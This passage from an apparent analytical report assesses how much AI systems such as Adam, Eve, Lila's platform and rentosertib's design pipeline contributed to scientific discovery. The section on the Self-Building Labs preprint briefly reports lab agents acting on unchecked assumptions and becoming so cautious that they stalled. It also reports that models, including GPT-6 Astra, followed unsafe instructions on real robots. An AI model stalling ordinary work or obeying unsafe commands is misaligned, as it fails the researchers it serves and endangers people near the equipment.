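If everything goes to plan, the whole process will take nearly eleven years, and the stage that AI shortened will make up about a seventh of that time. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before a candidate molecule exists, but that the work after that moves at the usual pace.

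The Phase 2a result is encouraging but weak. The 12-week trial divided 71 patients into four groups of about 18. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group that took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. But the trial mainly tested safety, and the figure that Insilico publicises comes from one of three dosing groups, so some of the difference may be due to chance and selection. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients continued their usual medicines and that rare side effects included liver toxicity.

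Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 dose on 9 September and called the trial the world's first for a drug from generative AI. The trial will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors will know which. It is a far harder test than the earlier one, though not a fully independent replication, because Insilico is running it.

Insilico publishes some of its attempts. It makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme and has nominated 31 candidates, of which 13 are cleared for human trials and only rentosertib has reached Phase 3. That one in 31 is the right context for a story about a single drug, but it isn't a success rate, because other candidates are still in earlier trials.

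*AI Meets IPF*, a post about the Phase 2a trial, says that the target and the drug design were "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". The seven-stage record does not support "entirely". People chose fibrosis as the problem and limited the software to certain classes of protein, among which it ranked TNIK first. People then chose the pocket in the protein where a drug should bind and specified features the molecules needed, and a second program generated structures that fitted. In laboratory tests, liver extracts broke down the first strong binders too fast and the compounds hardly dissolved, so the team had to improve them. People also planned the trials.

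AI supplied a central hypothesis and many of the candidate structures for rentosertib, but people had laid out the process. Rentosertib is therefore an AI-found drug but not an autonomous discovery. Approval in 2030 would put it on the top rung of the ladder without changing any entry in the record.

### The procedure applied to Adam

Adam is a good test because its builders published so much about it. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales finished the robot at the end of 2005 and reported its main results in *Science* in April 2009. It worked on "orphan" enzymes, which biologists know exist in yeast but have not matched to the genes that encode them.

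King explains the method in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*. One orphan enzyme was 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Adam found a gene that encodes the enzyme in the brown rat, then searched the yeast genome for genes that would produce similar proteins. It found three and hypothesised that each encodes the enzyme. It tested this by growing yeast strains that each lacked one of the genes, with and without chemicals involved in the reaction, and comparing their growth with that of normal yeast. It measured growth by how much light passed through each culture. To choose experiments, Adam gave each hypothesis a probability and each experiment a cost, and looked for the cheapest series that would eliminate all but one hypothesis.

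| Stage | What Adam did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Found the enzymes in its model that had no gene | Chose yeast and orphan enzymes, and built the model |
| Hypothesis | Matched genes to enzymes | Wrote the matching method and corrected the model by hand |
| Design | Chose strains and chemicals, and laid out the plates | Set the growth media and conditions |
| Physical execution | Ran up to 1,000 experiments a day | Supplied strains and materials, and made repairs |
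| Analysis | Decided whether growth supported each hypothesis | Worked out why biologists had missed the genes |
| Next step | Chose experiments by expected cost | Defined the goal and what counted as a cost |
| Writing up | Recorded its work in a formal language | Wrote the paper |

The entries for people come from several sources. The University of Cambridge says that two of its biologists helped build the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments. Sparkes and colleagues report that the group manually corrected conflicts it noticed in the data before letting Adam generate hypotheses. King drafted the manuscript, according to the list of contributions in Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*.

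Human interventions are poorly documented. King writes that Adam's hardware and software often broke down and needed a technician, but gives no count. Adam recorded 26,495 growth curves, so a log of the technician's visits would have been enough to calculate a rate. Sparkes and colleagues did not consider such robots cost-effective compared with human scientists, and Adam has since been retired, according to Discover.

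The record of attempts is much better. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the group released a separate file for each hypothesis. Twelve were new and passed the usual statistical test, which means that chance alone would produce such a clear difference in growth less than 5% of the time. Six others already had support in the literature, one appears to be wrong, and one was new but failed the test. Adam therefore made 1.7 attempts for each new result. King's later article counts seven hypotheses as already known and describes all 20 as confirmed, which is too generous because two missed the statistical threshold.

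Adam's apparent mistake had some of the strongest statistical support. Adam concluded that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and experiments with 11 chemicals supported this. But the gene also encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model contained no regulation of that kind, so Adam did not consider that explanation. The gene may have both functions. A statistical test could show that removing the gene changed the yeast's growth, but it could not show why the growth changed.

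The six results were already known but missing from the database that Adam relied on. They served as an accidental check on Adam's answers, since other scientists had reached the same ones by other means. The status of ARO8, a gene for the lysine enzyme, is less clear. The group counted it among the six, but a separate biochemical study in the Saccharomyces Genome Database still called the enzyme "as yet unidentified" before testing ARO8's product and reaching the same conclusion as Adam.

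On the ladder of evidence, Adam's results passed peer review and have good public data, but replication is less complete. Sparkes and colleagues write that the findings have been "independently verified", but they cite a paper in which the group that built Adam tested three genes by hand. Those tests measured the enzyme reaction directly, which Adam could not do, and supported the claims about all three genes. Only two of the three were among the twelve new results, so for the other ten the 2009 paper had only growth measurements. Two years after publication, King knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce the work. The study of ARO8 later summarised in the yeast database gives outside support for one gene.

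Some of the results have reached the top rung. NCBI's *2-aminoadipate transaminase [Saccharomyces cerevisiae S288C]*, an entry in a US government gene database, gives the gene YER152C the function that Adam proposed. Biologists had not characterised that gene at all in 2009. The entry may rest on the group's own tests, so it is evidence that the result has been used, but not that it has been replicated.

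Critics mostly disputed the significance of the results. Some said that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name than "robot scientist". Sparkes and colleagues replied that assistants don't usually form hypotheses or decide which experiments will test them. In Times Higher Education's *Should we make way for the robots and leave the lab?*, a Dr Sharkey called Adam "an autonomous (research) lab" that would always need human intelligence. The quoted phrase fits the seven-stage record well, because Adam ran the loop but people had set the problem and supplied nearly all the background knowledge. King's group also considered the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do. King answered with Alan Turing's analogy that teachers don't get all the credit for what their pupils discover. The analogy is reasonable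 for the twelve new results, because nobody had told Adam which genes to name.

The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams wrote in a letter to *Science* that they saw "no mechanism" by which machines could produce a scientific revolution. *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009) responded that critics' failure to imagine a mechanism doesn't show that none exists. This dispute is about what later machines might do, and neither side's argument depends on whether Adam was right about the genes. King, who built Adam, conceded to *Communications of the ACM* that Adam stored far more facts than any person knows but had no deep understanding of biology, and said he did not think it could produce a cleverer hypothesis than a human could.

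## What university and publicly funded robot laboratories have found

Early in 2009, around the time Adam's results appeared in *Science*, Ross King's group finished the hardware of a second robot scientist, Eve. Adam had matched yeast genes to enzymes, while Eve looks for drugs and can test more than 10,000 compounds a day, according to Sparkes and colleagues. The group began with malaria and other tropical diseases because biologists already know which parasite causes each one, a drug only has to kill that parasite, and there is little competition from the pharmaceutical industry.

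### Eve's malaria leads

Malaria parasites need an enzyme called DHFR to grow. Older malaria drugs block it, but many parasites have evolved resistance. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how people turned yeast into a test for new DHFR drugs. They made three yeast strains, replacing the yeast's own DHFR gene with the parasite's gene, a drug-resistant version of it, or the human gene. The robot Eve then grew the strains together in tiny wells, with one compound in each well. A compound that stops both strains with parasite genes but lets the strain with the human gene grow might kill the parasite without poisoning the patient. Each test of this kind took about a month of one person's work and cost $15,000 to develop.

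Eve could test every compound in a collection and then retest the promising ones at several doses. It could also choose which compounds to test, using a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. It favoured compounds whose predicted activity was both high and uncertain, which let it pursue promising compounds while also gathering data on unfamiliar chemistry.

Eve made its best-known finding by testing every compound in a collection of about 1,600 existing drugs, which the group considered too small to be worth searching selectively. TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, stood out. The group then tested it directly on the enzyme DHFR. A concentration of 0.16 micromolar halved the activity of DHFR from the parasite *Plasmodium vivax*, while halving the activity of the human enzyme took more than 165 micromolar, about a thousand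 times as much. The result was useful, but Eve reached it by automation, since people had told it to test the whole collection.

The finding was also only partly new. Earlier studies had shown that TNP-470 and related compounds slow the growth of another malaria parasite in the laboratory and reduce infection in mice, and had linked these effects to a different enzyme. Eve identified a second target.

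The group did try the selective mode on the real equipment. Eve started with results for 4,800 compounds and then tested three further rounds of 96 that its software had chosen. But the evidence that this saves money comes from a simulation. Williams and colleagues took the results of a complete screen of 14,400 compounds and let the program see each one only when it asked for that compound. They then calculated:

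net saving = cost of tests avoided − value of hits missed − cost of the learning rounds

In the *P. vivax* example from Eve's developers, testing between a third and a half of the compound collection was cheapest. They expect larger savings with larger collections, but they did not measure the cost of a drug search with and without Eve.

Williams and colleagues describe engineering the yeast and defining the prediction problem as "the extent of human intellectual effort" in the selective trial. People also maintained Eve, supplied the yeast and started some of the programs by hand. For TNP-470, they ran the enzyme tests too, which linked the compound's effect on yeast to the parasite's enzyme.

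The same collection of drugs produced another lead, triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient used in toothpaste. According to *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target*, triclosan blocks the enzyme DHFR from two malaria species, including the drug-resistant forms. Eve confirmed this at doses from 1 to 20 micromolar, and people confirmed it again on agar plates. As with TNP-470, researchers already knew that triclosan acts against malaria, and the new finding was that it targets DHFR.

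Neither compound has become a malaria treatment. Researchers have since tested triclosan as a coating that mosquitoes pick up when they land on it. In *Contact-mediated triclosan delivery for transmission blocking of Plasmodium in Anopheles stephensi*, the highest doses cut the number of parasites in the mosquitoes' guts by more than 86%. The experiment did not test whether triclosan was acting on DHFR, so it does not replicate Eve's result. Eve's leads have passed peer review and the screening data are public, but the robot's builders and their collaborators ran the confirming tests.

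### Language models and robots in chemistry

Coscientist, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Nature* in December 2023, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals and write code for a robot that dispenses liquids. From a request in plain English, it planned and ran two standard reactions for joining carbon atoms, though a person moved the plates between machines. Chemists had known both reactions for decades, so the work showed that a language model could operate a chemistry robot, but it did not discover anything about chemistry.

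A later system, AutoLabs, could plan experiments that its robot could not fully carry out. R&D World reports that its developers tried 20 arrangements of language-model agents on five test experiments, with ten runs of each arrangement. The final version loaded its instructions into the equipment for four of the five experiments, but the robot could fully carry out only two.

In 2023 the group behind Berkeley's A-Lab reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Sisson recounts that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The group later corrected the paper, withdrawing four materials because the evidence was inconclusive and a fifth because it had been in the system's training data, which left 36.

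Much of the work in self-driving chemistry laboratories aims to improve a known process, so it avoids disputes about novelty. In June 2026, for example, NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* described a laboratory that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for faster and more selective ways to make industrial chemicals. Manufacturers could check such a result by running the recipe. But such a result improves a product rather than a theory, which was King's complaint about most robot scientists.

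### Eve rebuilt for yeast biology

King now works at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, where his group has rebuilt Eve to study yeast. Chalmers announced the result on 30 September 2026. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed-loop laboratory that combines language models, automated reasoning and robots.

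Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues published the full account, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), in June, but the work is older than the announcement. A preprint with the same title appeared in 2025, and the group used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the language models of late 2026 could do in the same laboratory.

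The system formed its hypotheses from about 60,000 facts in public databases, such as which chemicals harm a yeast strain that lacks a particular gene. A logic program found 735 patterns in these facts. A statistical model linked the patterns to amino acid levels that another laboratory had measured in 4,678 yeast strains, each missing one gene. For instance, strains that are sensitive to lithium tend to contain little arginine. From this, the system derived the testable hypothesis that extra arginine helps yeast withstand lithium. In total, it produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

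The language model designed the experiments. One agent explained a hypothesis and drafted several plans to test it, another picked the best plan, and a third translated that plan into a file that software could check and the robots could follow. If the file failed a check, the agent tried again, up to three times. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that ordinary rule-based programs could have replaced the language model in some steps but would have taken longer to develop. The model did poorly on hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes confused an increase with a decrease.

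To test a hypothesis, robots fill a plate with yeast, a stressful chemical such as caffeine, and different doses of the amino acid that the model connects with that stress. As a control, some wells get an amino acid that the model does not connect with it. Eve grows the yeast for 20 hours and tracks how cloudy each well becomes. Other machines then extract the contents of the cells and measure them in a mass spectrometer, which shows whether the extra amino acid built up inside. The study included 976 such measurements, 336 of them on quality-control samples.

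Leaving out the term for the control, the analysis fits this equation to the growth data:

log(growth) = a + b × stress + c × dose + d × (stress × dose)

Here *b* is the harm from the stressful chemical alone and *c* is the effect of the amino acid alone. The hypothesis concerns *d*, which is zero if the amino acid has the same proportional effect with or without the stress, positive if the amino acid protects the yeast, and negative if it makes the stress worse.

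The group reports results for nine hypotheses. Eight had their own experiments, and the system checked the ninth, on proline and formic acid, against data it already had.

| Added compound | Stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific to the compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
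| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | Unclear | No |

Three of the nine predictions about resistance came true, and only the one about arginine and caffeine was correct in every respect. Arginine built up inside the cells, as intended, and made caffeine more toxic. Each extra millimole of arginine per litre cut growth by a further 19%, which compounds to about 65% at 5 millimoles per litre. The control amino acid cut growth by 32% at that dose. Caffeine and arginine both act on a protein complex that controls growth, and the group suggests that this explains the effect.

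The other two successes are less clear. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, but glutamate levels inside the cells did not rise, so something the cells make from it may be responsible. Aminoadipate improved growth under formic acid by 7% per millimole, but its level inside the cells did not rise as predicted. Both chemicals are highly toxic to yeast on their own, and the group warns that this could distort the combined effect.

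In six of the nine cases the added compound had a clear effect on resistance, and the system predicted the direction of that effect correctly in three of the six, no better than coin tosses would do on average. Six cases are too few to show that the predictions are worthless, but they provide no evidence that the system can predict the direction of an effect, a limitation the announcement leaves out. The system may still be good at finding pairs of chemicals that interact. To test that, the group would have to compare the system's choices with pairs picked at random, and the paper has no such comparison.

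Some failed predictions were also informative. Lysine clearly protected yeast against concentrated sugar, although the system had predicted the opposite. In the test of glutamate and formic acid, the control amino acid, alanine, nearly cancelled the acid's effect. Alanine's effect was larger than the one under test.

The system closed the loop only once, when it tested a hypothesis about aminoadipate that came from a statistical analysis of the earlier formic acid experiment. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock. The other hypotheses all came from existing databases, so most of the study was a single pass from hypothesis to result.

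People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates, carried files between machines that had no network connection, and reviewed every plan for safety. They also chose yeast and the type of hypothesis, built the analysis, and wrote the paper. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needed no intellectual input beyond setting its scope and limits, but they also say the workflow "is not fully automated". They don't report how many times people intervened. In Wik's article, King says human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

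The new system is more flexible than Adam, because the language model can turn many kinds of hypothesis into a plan for the robots, but its record on hypotheses is weaker. It made three correct predictions out of nine, while Adam produced 12 new results from 20 hypotheses, although the two studies addressed different kinds of question. The group deserves credit for publishing its failures along with the data and code, which lets readers work out the success rate. The figure of 1,933 hypotheses measures activity, and Eve would need almost four and a half years to test them all if it grew one plate at a time.

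*Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (Gower, 2026), a thesis by one of the system's developers, also bears on Kitano's comparison between science and Go. AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts its play according to the rewards. Gower argues that this is a poor model for science because results arrive slowly and are expensive to evaluate, and the reward is hard to define. He prefers active learning, in which a program picks the experiments it will learn the most from, as Eve did in its selective mode.

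### ARIA's test of working systems

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, is testing AI scientists built by other groups. In October 2025, ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* offered up to £500,000 each to teams that already had a working system and could use it on a research problem for up to nine months. The agency planned to spend £3 million on five or six projects. According to ARIA's *AI in Science*, it received 245 applications, more than for any of its earlier calls, and doubled the budget to £6 million to fund 12 projects.

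One project looks for the reasons that lysosomes, the parts of a cell that break down waste, fail with age. Others involve cancer vaccines, protein from microbes, and ways to deliver DNA into cells. Universities lead some of the projects and companies lead others. One of the companies, Lila Sciences, will use its system to look for better quantum dots, which are tiny crystals used in displays.

Each team has to attempt a base problem, which it should be confident its system can solve, and an extension problem, which it should expect the system to struggle with. In *Why we're exploring AI Scientists* (Rowstron, 2025), ARIA's technology chief explains that he wants to find the limits of what the systems can do, and above all to see whether one can run an experiment that fails, work out why, and design a better one.

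Several of the rules address weaknesses in earlier claims:

- The final report must state clearly what people did to help.
- ARIA staff visit each team once to verify that the AI system is doing the work.
- The deliverables are a hypothesis, experiments and a report, so a team can be paid even if its hypothesis turns out to be wrong.

The last rule matters because a team that gets paid either way has less reason to exaggerate. But the teams propose their own problems, so solving a base problem may show only that the team picked an easy one. The call also doesn't require a comparison with human scientists working on the same problem, and without one, ARIA can't say how much time or money a system saved. The extension problems should be more informative, particularly if the reports explain why a system failed.

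ARIA had published no results by June 2026, when its website listed all 12 projects as active. It wanted them to start in January 2026, so a nine-month project that started on time should have finished at the end of September or in October. ARIA has the right to publish a summary of the outcomes. Until it does, the number of applications shows only that many groups believe they have an AI scientist, not whether the systems work.

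### Where the robots stop

Reports on daily operation suggest some of the problems the ARIA teams are likely to face. A-Lab students fix jams and spills from bed, and Sisson describes a machine that the robots could not start until the group attached a fake finger to it. The laboratory now runs about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that figure measures only activity. An AI agent interprets results and proposes experiments, while people still set the direction of the research and decide what to test next.

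Laboratories can avoid rebuilding equipment by giving a robot hands that can use the equipment they already have. Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026), in *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist*, describe a robot that moves between a reactor and an analytical instrument and cleans the reactor between runs. Its yields and purity matched those of human chemists. From the timing of individual steps, they estimate that a robot running several reactors around the clock could complete 12 times as many reactions a week as a person. Andrew Cooper, one of the robot's developers, also leads an ARIA project at the University of Liverpool to give a mobile robot a better "brain".

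Setting up a robot for a new experiment takes even more skilled labour than keeping it running. Engineers have to connect the instruments, program the movements and often start again when someone moves a machine. In an October 2026 preprint, *Self-Building Labs*, a group led from the University of Toronto described a system that takes over some of this work (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The group gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra photographs of a laboratory, the model numbers of its equipment and a scientific goal. The agent built a 3D simulation of the laboratory, worked out which abilities were missing, and practised the movements in the simulation before trying them on the real robots.

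The simulation was accurate enough for carrying a plate across the room but not for inserting it into a tight holder. For that, the agent experimented on the real robot and used force sensors to detect when the plate touched the edge. The agent was too slow to control a chemistry experiment this way every time, so once a sequence worked, it saved the sequence as an ordinary program. The program runs without the language model and calls the agent back only if conditions change.

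In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots from cadmium and sulphur. It carried out 236 liquid-handling commands to prepare a 96-well plate, then moved, sealed and loaded the plate in 19 robotic stages. The plate covered 48 combinations of acidity and ingredients. After eight hours at 60 °C, the brightest well was one of the least acidic. People had supplied the goal, approved the plan and prepared the stock solutions by hand. The system did not use the result to choose another experiment, so the demonstration tested its ability to set up and run a procedure rather than to make discoveries.

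In another test, the agent took about 90 minutes to model the plumbing of an existing chemistry platform with 28 channels. The model predicted when liquid would reach a sensor to within 1.4 seconds, over journeys of five to ten minutes. An operator still had to help the agent work out how far to lower a needle into a vial, because the cameras could not show the depth. The agent also designed a missing vial holder, printed it and installed it with a robotic arm. Some of the more ambitious demonstrations, including one of a robot taking samples between floors by lift, took place only in simulation.

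Bai and colleagues report several failures. Some instruments broke down without sending an error message, so the agent could not detect the problem. Agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, and at other times were so cautious that they stopped making progress. When two agents disagreed, they could repeat the same exchange until a person settled the matter. The group also warns that safety limits must not depend on the language model, because GPT-6 Astra and other models have followed unsafe instructions in tests on real robots.

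The preprint does not show how much labour the system saves. It reports that the job took ninety minutes, but not how long an engineer would take to do the same job or how many hours people spent supervising the agent and correcting its mistakes. Bai and colleagues list measuring the labour saved as the next step, which would also help to answer King's doubt about whether robot scientists save time or money.

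### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It connects the national laboratories' computers, data and instruments with AI systems, and funds projects that use them.

The department announced a new round of awards on 8 October 2026. SLAC, a national laboratory in California, will lead a project on catalysts that connects AI reasoning directly with experiments, and will take part in eight others in fields including fusion, biology and microelectronics (SLAC, 2026). The announcement uses "Super Intelligence" as a label for AI in general, whereas Lila Sciences uses a similar phrase to mean systems that surpass human scientists.

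SLAC describes what the projects will do but reports no productivity gain so far, which is reasonable because they have only just won their funding. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. To measure this, the department would have to define output, divide it by the money or working hours spent, and publish the figure for the year before the mission began. If it counts experiments or papers as output, AI could double the figure without producing more discoveries. A count of replicated findings or working materials would be harder to raise, but would take years to collect.

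## Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs: promises, money and results

Two American start-ups have raised far more than ARIA's £6 million to build robotic laboratories, and both announced their first funding rounds before making any results public. Lila Sciences had raised $550 million by October 2025, and Periodic Labs raised $300 million in one round in September 2025. Both companies argue that an AI system can't learn to do science from text alone and needs a laboratory where it can test ideas and find out which are wrong.

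### Lila's aim, money and laboratory

Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm behind the vaccine maker Moderna, developed Lila in private for three years before introducing it in March 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *Scientific 'superintelligence' firm Lila launches with $200m*. Lila's aim is "scientific superintelligence", but the phrase is used in different senses. The strongest is an AI that surpasses people at every step of the scientific method. SiliconANGLE's *Lila Sciences raises $200M to accelerate autonomous scientific research* (2025) describes a milder version, a set of agents that help human scientists form hypotheses and then design and run the experiments. In a job advertisement, Lila Sciences calls itself "the world's first scientific superintelligence platform". Because the company uses the same phrase for its goal and its current product, it is hard to hold it to the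 goal.

Geoffrey von Maltzahn, Lila's chief executive, described the goal in more measurable terms at the launch. He expects the leader in the field to be whoever "runs the scientific method at the largest scale, speed and intelligence". Outsiders could count and time a laboratory's experiments, but a company could lead on both measures without discovering anything.

Lila raised its first $200 million from Flagship, General Catalyst, the ARK Venture Fund, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and several others. A second round of $350 million brought the total to $550 million (Bowden 2025, *Lila Sciences Raises $350M Series A to Expand Its Reach*). *Periodic Labs*, Maini's profile of Lila's rival, puts Lila's valuation in that round at more than $1.3 billion. The profile still gave Lila's total as $550 million in June 2026, so the company had apparently announced no further round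 by then.

Lila calls its laboratories AI Science Factories. Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, written for investors, describes a closed loop in which robots carry out experiments with little human oversight, the model trains on the results, and the updated model proposes the next experiments. Sacra expects hundreds of these rounds a week. The newest factory, a 270,000-square-foot building in Alewife, Massachusetts, is meant to run this loop around the clock. Lila gave no opening date when it described the building in August 2026.

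Lila's automated laboratories are meant to produce training data as well as discoveries. In a podcast summarised in Web Directions' *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, two of Lila's leaders, Andrew Beam and Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli, call the laboratories an "infinite token generator". Tokens are the fragments of text on which language models train. An experiment that discovers nothing can therefore still be worth its cost to Lila. That makes sense as engineering, but the number of experiments could grow for years before outsiders had a discovery to check.

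### What Lila has shown

At its launch, Lila said it had produced genetic medicines that outperform those on the market, hundreds of new antibodies and other binding molecules, materials that capture carbon, and a catalyst for making green hydrogen, which is split from water using renewable electricity. These would all be outcomes if they held up. But SiliconANGLE reported that Lila admitted it had not made the results public, so no independent academic had reviewed them.

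To compare Lila's catalyst with existing ones, a chemist would need to know what it is made of, how much electricity is needed to make a kilogram of hydrogen with it and how long it lasts. Without that information, "a new catalyst" could mean a major advance or a minor variation on an existing material. StationLM's notes on the same podcast list hydrogen catalysts among the topics, so Lila was evidently still interested in them in 2026.

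In August 2026, Lila published a much fuller account of its work on messenger RNA (mRNA). mRNA carries the instructions for making a protein, and an mRNA medicine gets the patient's cells to make that protein. Enzymes destroy most mRNA within minutes or hours, so a longer-lasting version could mean smaller or fewer doses.

Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) describes how a scientist asks the model in plain language for a sequence with some property, such as extreme stability. The model designs candidates, adjusting the protein-coding part together with the stretches on either side. One affects how readily a cell starts reading the message, and the other how quickly the message breaks down. The model then scores its candidates, the factories make the best ones and test them in living cells, and the measurements go back into the model.

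By August Lila had tested more than 950,000 sequences this way, about 17 times as many as a year earlier. That is roughly 2,400 a day, a quarter of the rate that Jensen's university laboratory reached with bacteria. The two kinds of experiment are too different to rank the laboratories by these rates, a problem with activity measures in general.

The main result concerns erythropoietin, a protein that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Lila's mRNA produced as much of it on day 15 as a benchmark mRNA did on day 2. Suppose that both molecules start at the same output and decay exponentially with half-life *h*:

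output after *t* days = initial output × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If both versions started with the same output, Lila's mRNA would need a half-life seven and a half times as long for the two outputs to match, because 15 divided by its half-life must equal 2 divided by the benchmark's. The gain in stability could be much smaller if Lila's version started with a higher output. But Lila also measured mRNA half-lives directly in a line of human liver cells, for erythropoietin and five other proteins, and its sequences outlasted the benchmarks in every case.

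The repetition of the result in five more proteins is the best evidence Lila has published. Some of the 950,000 sequences will look good by luck, but that luck would be unlikely to carry over to other proteins. Lila acknowledges that it could compare its sequences only with published ones, because other companies keep their own formulations secret. The result therefore supports the claim that Lila's sequences are better than any published, but doesn't establish that they are better than any in use.

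### The CAR-T experiment in monkeys

Lila next used its long-lasting mRNA in CAR-T therapy, which alters a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, so that they kill a chosen target. The therapy has produced lasting remissions in some blood cancers. Normally a manufacturer has to remove, engineer and return the patient's T cells, which is slow and very expensive. Several companies are trying to alter the cells inside the body instead, by injecting mRNA in tiny fat particles that T cells take up. Lila's version directs T cells against B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies.

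Von Maltzahn suggested the project over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025. Three Lila scientists, none of whom had worked on CAR-T, designed the mRNA and began testing it in cells within two weeks. They moved on to mice and then to monkeys. In the monkeys, Lila's treatment cut the number of B cells in the blood almost to zero by day 4. Lila writes that it kept them there through day 14, but the company's own chart shows them back at 45% of the starting level on that day, so the treatment was wearing off. It still did better than the competing treatment, with which B cells had rebounded to 146%.

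In its written account, Lila does not identify the competing treatment or say how many monkeys received each treatment. If each group had three monkeys, one unusual animal could explain much of the difference.

The measurements also cover only B cells in the blood. Another company, Sail, presented results from a similar therapy in May 2025, two months before Lila's project began. According to Drug Discovery News' *Bringing RNA therapies full circle with transient CAR T*, Sail's treatment also removed B cells from the spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow of mice. The B cells that later returned were young, a pattern that researchers associate with a reset of the immune system. So the return of B cells in Lila's monkeys need not count against the treatment, but it matters which kind came back.

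The seven-stage record for the project looks like this:

| Stage | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People: the chief executive suggested CAR-T |
| Hypothesis | People: that the stable mRNA would improve the therapy |
| Design | Both: the scientists designed the treatment with the platform |
| Physical execution | Not stated for the animal tests |
| Analysis | Not stated |
| Next step | People: the team moved from cells to mice to monkeys |
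| Writing up | Not stated, though Lila presented the work at a conference |

Judged by these entries, the work was a human project that used a powerful design tool, much like the search that led to rentosertib. It still ranks as an announcement on the ladder of evidence because Lila has published charts but not the underlying measurements, and outside specialists have not reviewed them.

Lila estimates that the work took under six months and cost a tenth of what a conventional programme would. It doesn't say whether the estimate includes any of the cost of building the platform. If it doesn't, the figure covers only the cost of one more project for a company that has already spent heavily on laboratories, not the full cost of doing research this way.

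Before the August account appeared, an unsigned article on the site Mentat complained that Lila had given a talk and released nothing else. The article also describes Lila's favourite comparison, which is with Capstan Therapeutics, the owner of a rival CAR-T programme. AbbVie bought Capstan for up to $2.1 billion, and by Lila's account Capstan had reached its lead treatment after about 13 designs. Lila went through hundreds of thousands of design rounds for a few million dollars. But a purchase price includes what the buyer hopes to earn, so it can't be compared with a research budget. And if 13 designs were enough to produce something worth that much to AbbVie, Lila still has to show that going through several hundred thousand more benefits patients.

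### Amazon Discovery Labs

Amazon became Lila's largest known customer on 1 December 2026, when it announced Amazon Discovery Labs and committed up to $100 million to the labs. East Money's *Amazon to Pay AI Start-up Lila Sciences up to $100 Million to Use Its Platform* (2026) makes clear that the money is payment for a service, not an investment in Lila. Amazon will own all the discoveries and the intellectual property, according to CFi.CN's *Amazon Bets 100 Million on AI Materials Laboratory* (2026). Some of the money may return to Amazon, because its cloud division is Lila's main computing provider.

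People at Amazon chose the first four problems: cooling data centres with less energy, making lower-carbon fuels for aircraft and heavy transport, finding heat-sealable coatings for packaging, and removing tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. Within each problem, Lila's system uses the results of its experiments to choose the next ones (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*).

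Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026) reports that Amazon will count a material as a discovery only if it works in the real world. A coolant, for example, must stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. Amazon reasons that many materials pass a laboratory test but then cost too much, wear out quickly or are hard to produce in bulk. A material that met Amazon's standard would reach the top rung of the ladder of evidence, and Amazon has a good reason to be strict, since it would have to use the material itself.

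But the test has no deadline and no published thresholds, such as how many months the coolant must last or what it may cost. Amazon will also judge the outcome. Because it owns the results, it could declare success and keep the formula secret, leaving outsiders with only the announcement and perhaps a lower electricity bill at a data centre as evidence. The only date attached to the programme is 2027, when Amazon plans to offer the technology to other companies, according to Al Bayan's *Amazon Invests $100 Million to Speed Up Materials Discovery* (2026). Amazon could meet that date without having found any materials.

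If ARIA publishes a report on Lila's quantum-dot project, it may be the first account of Lila's system from an organization that has visited to check who does the work.

### Periodic's aim, money and laboratory

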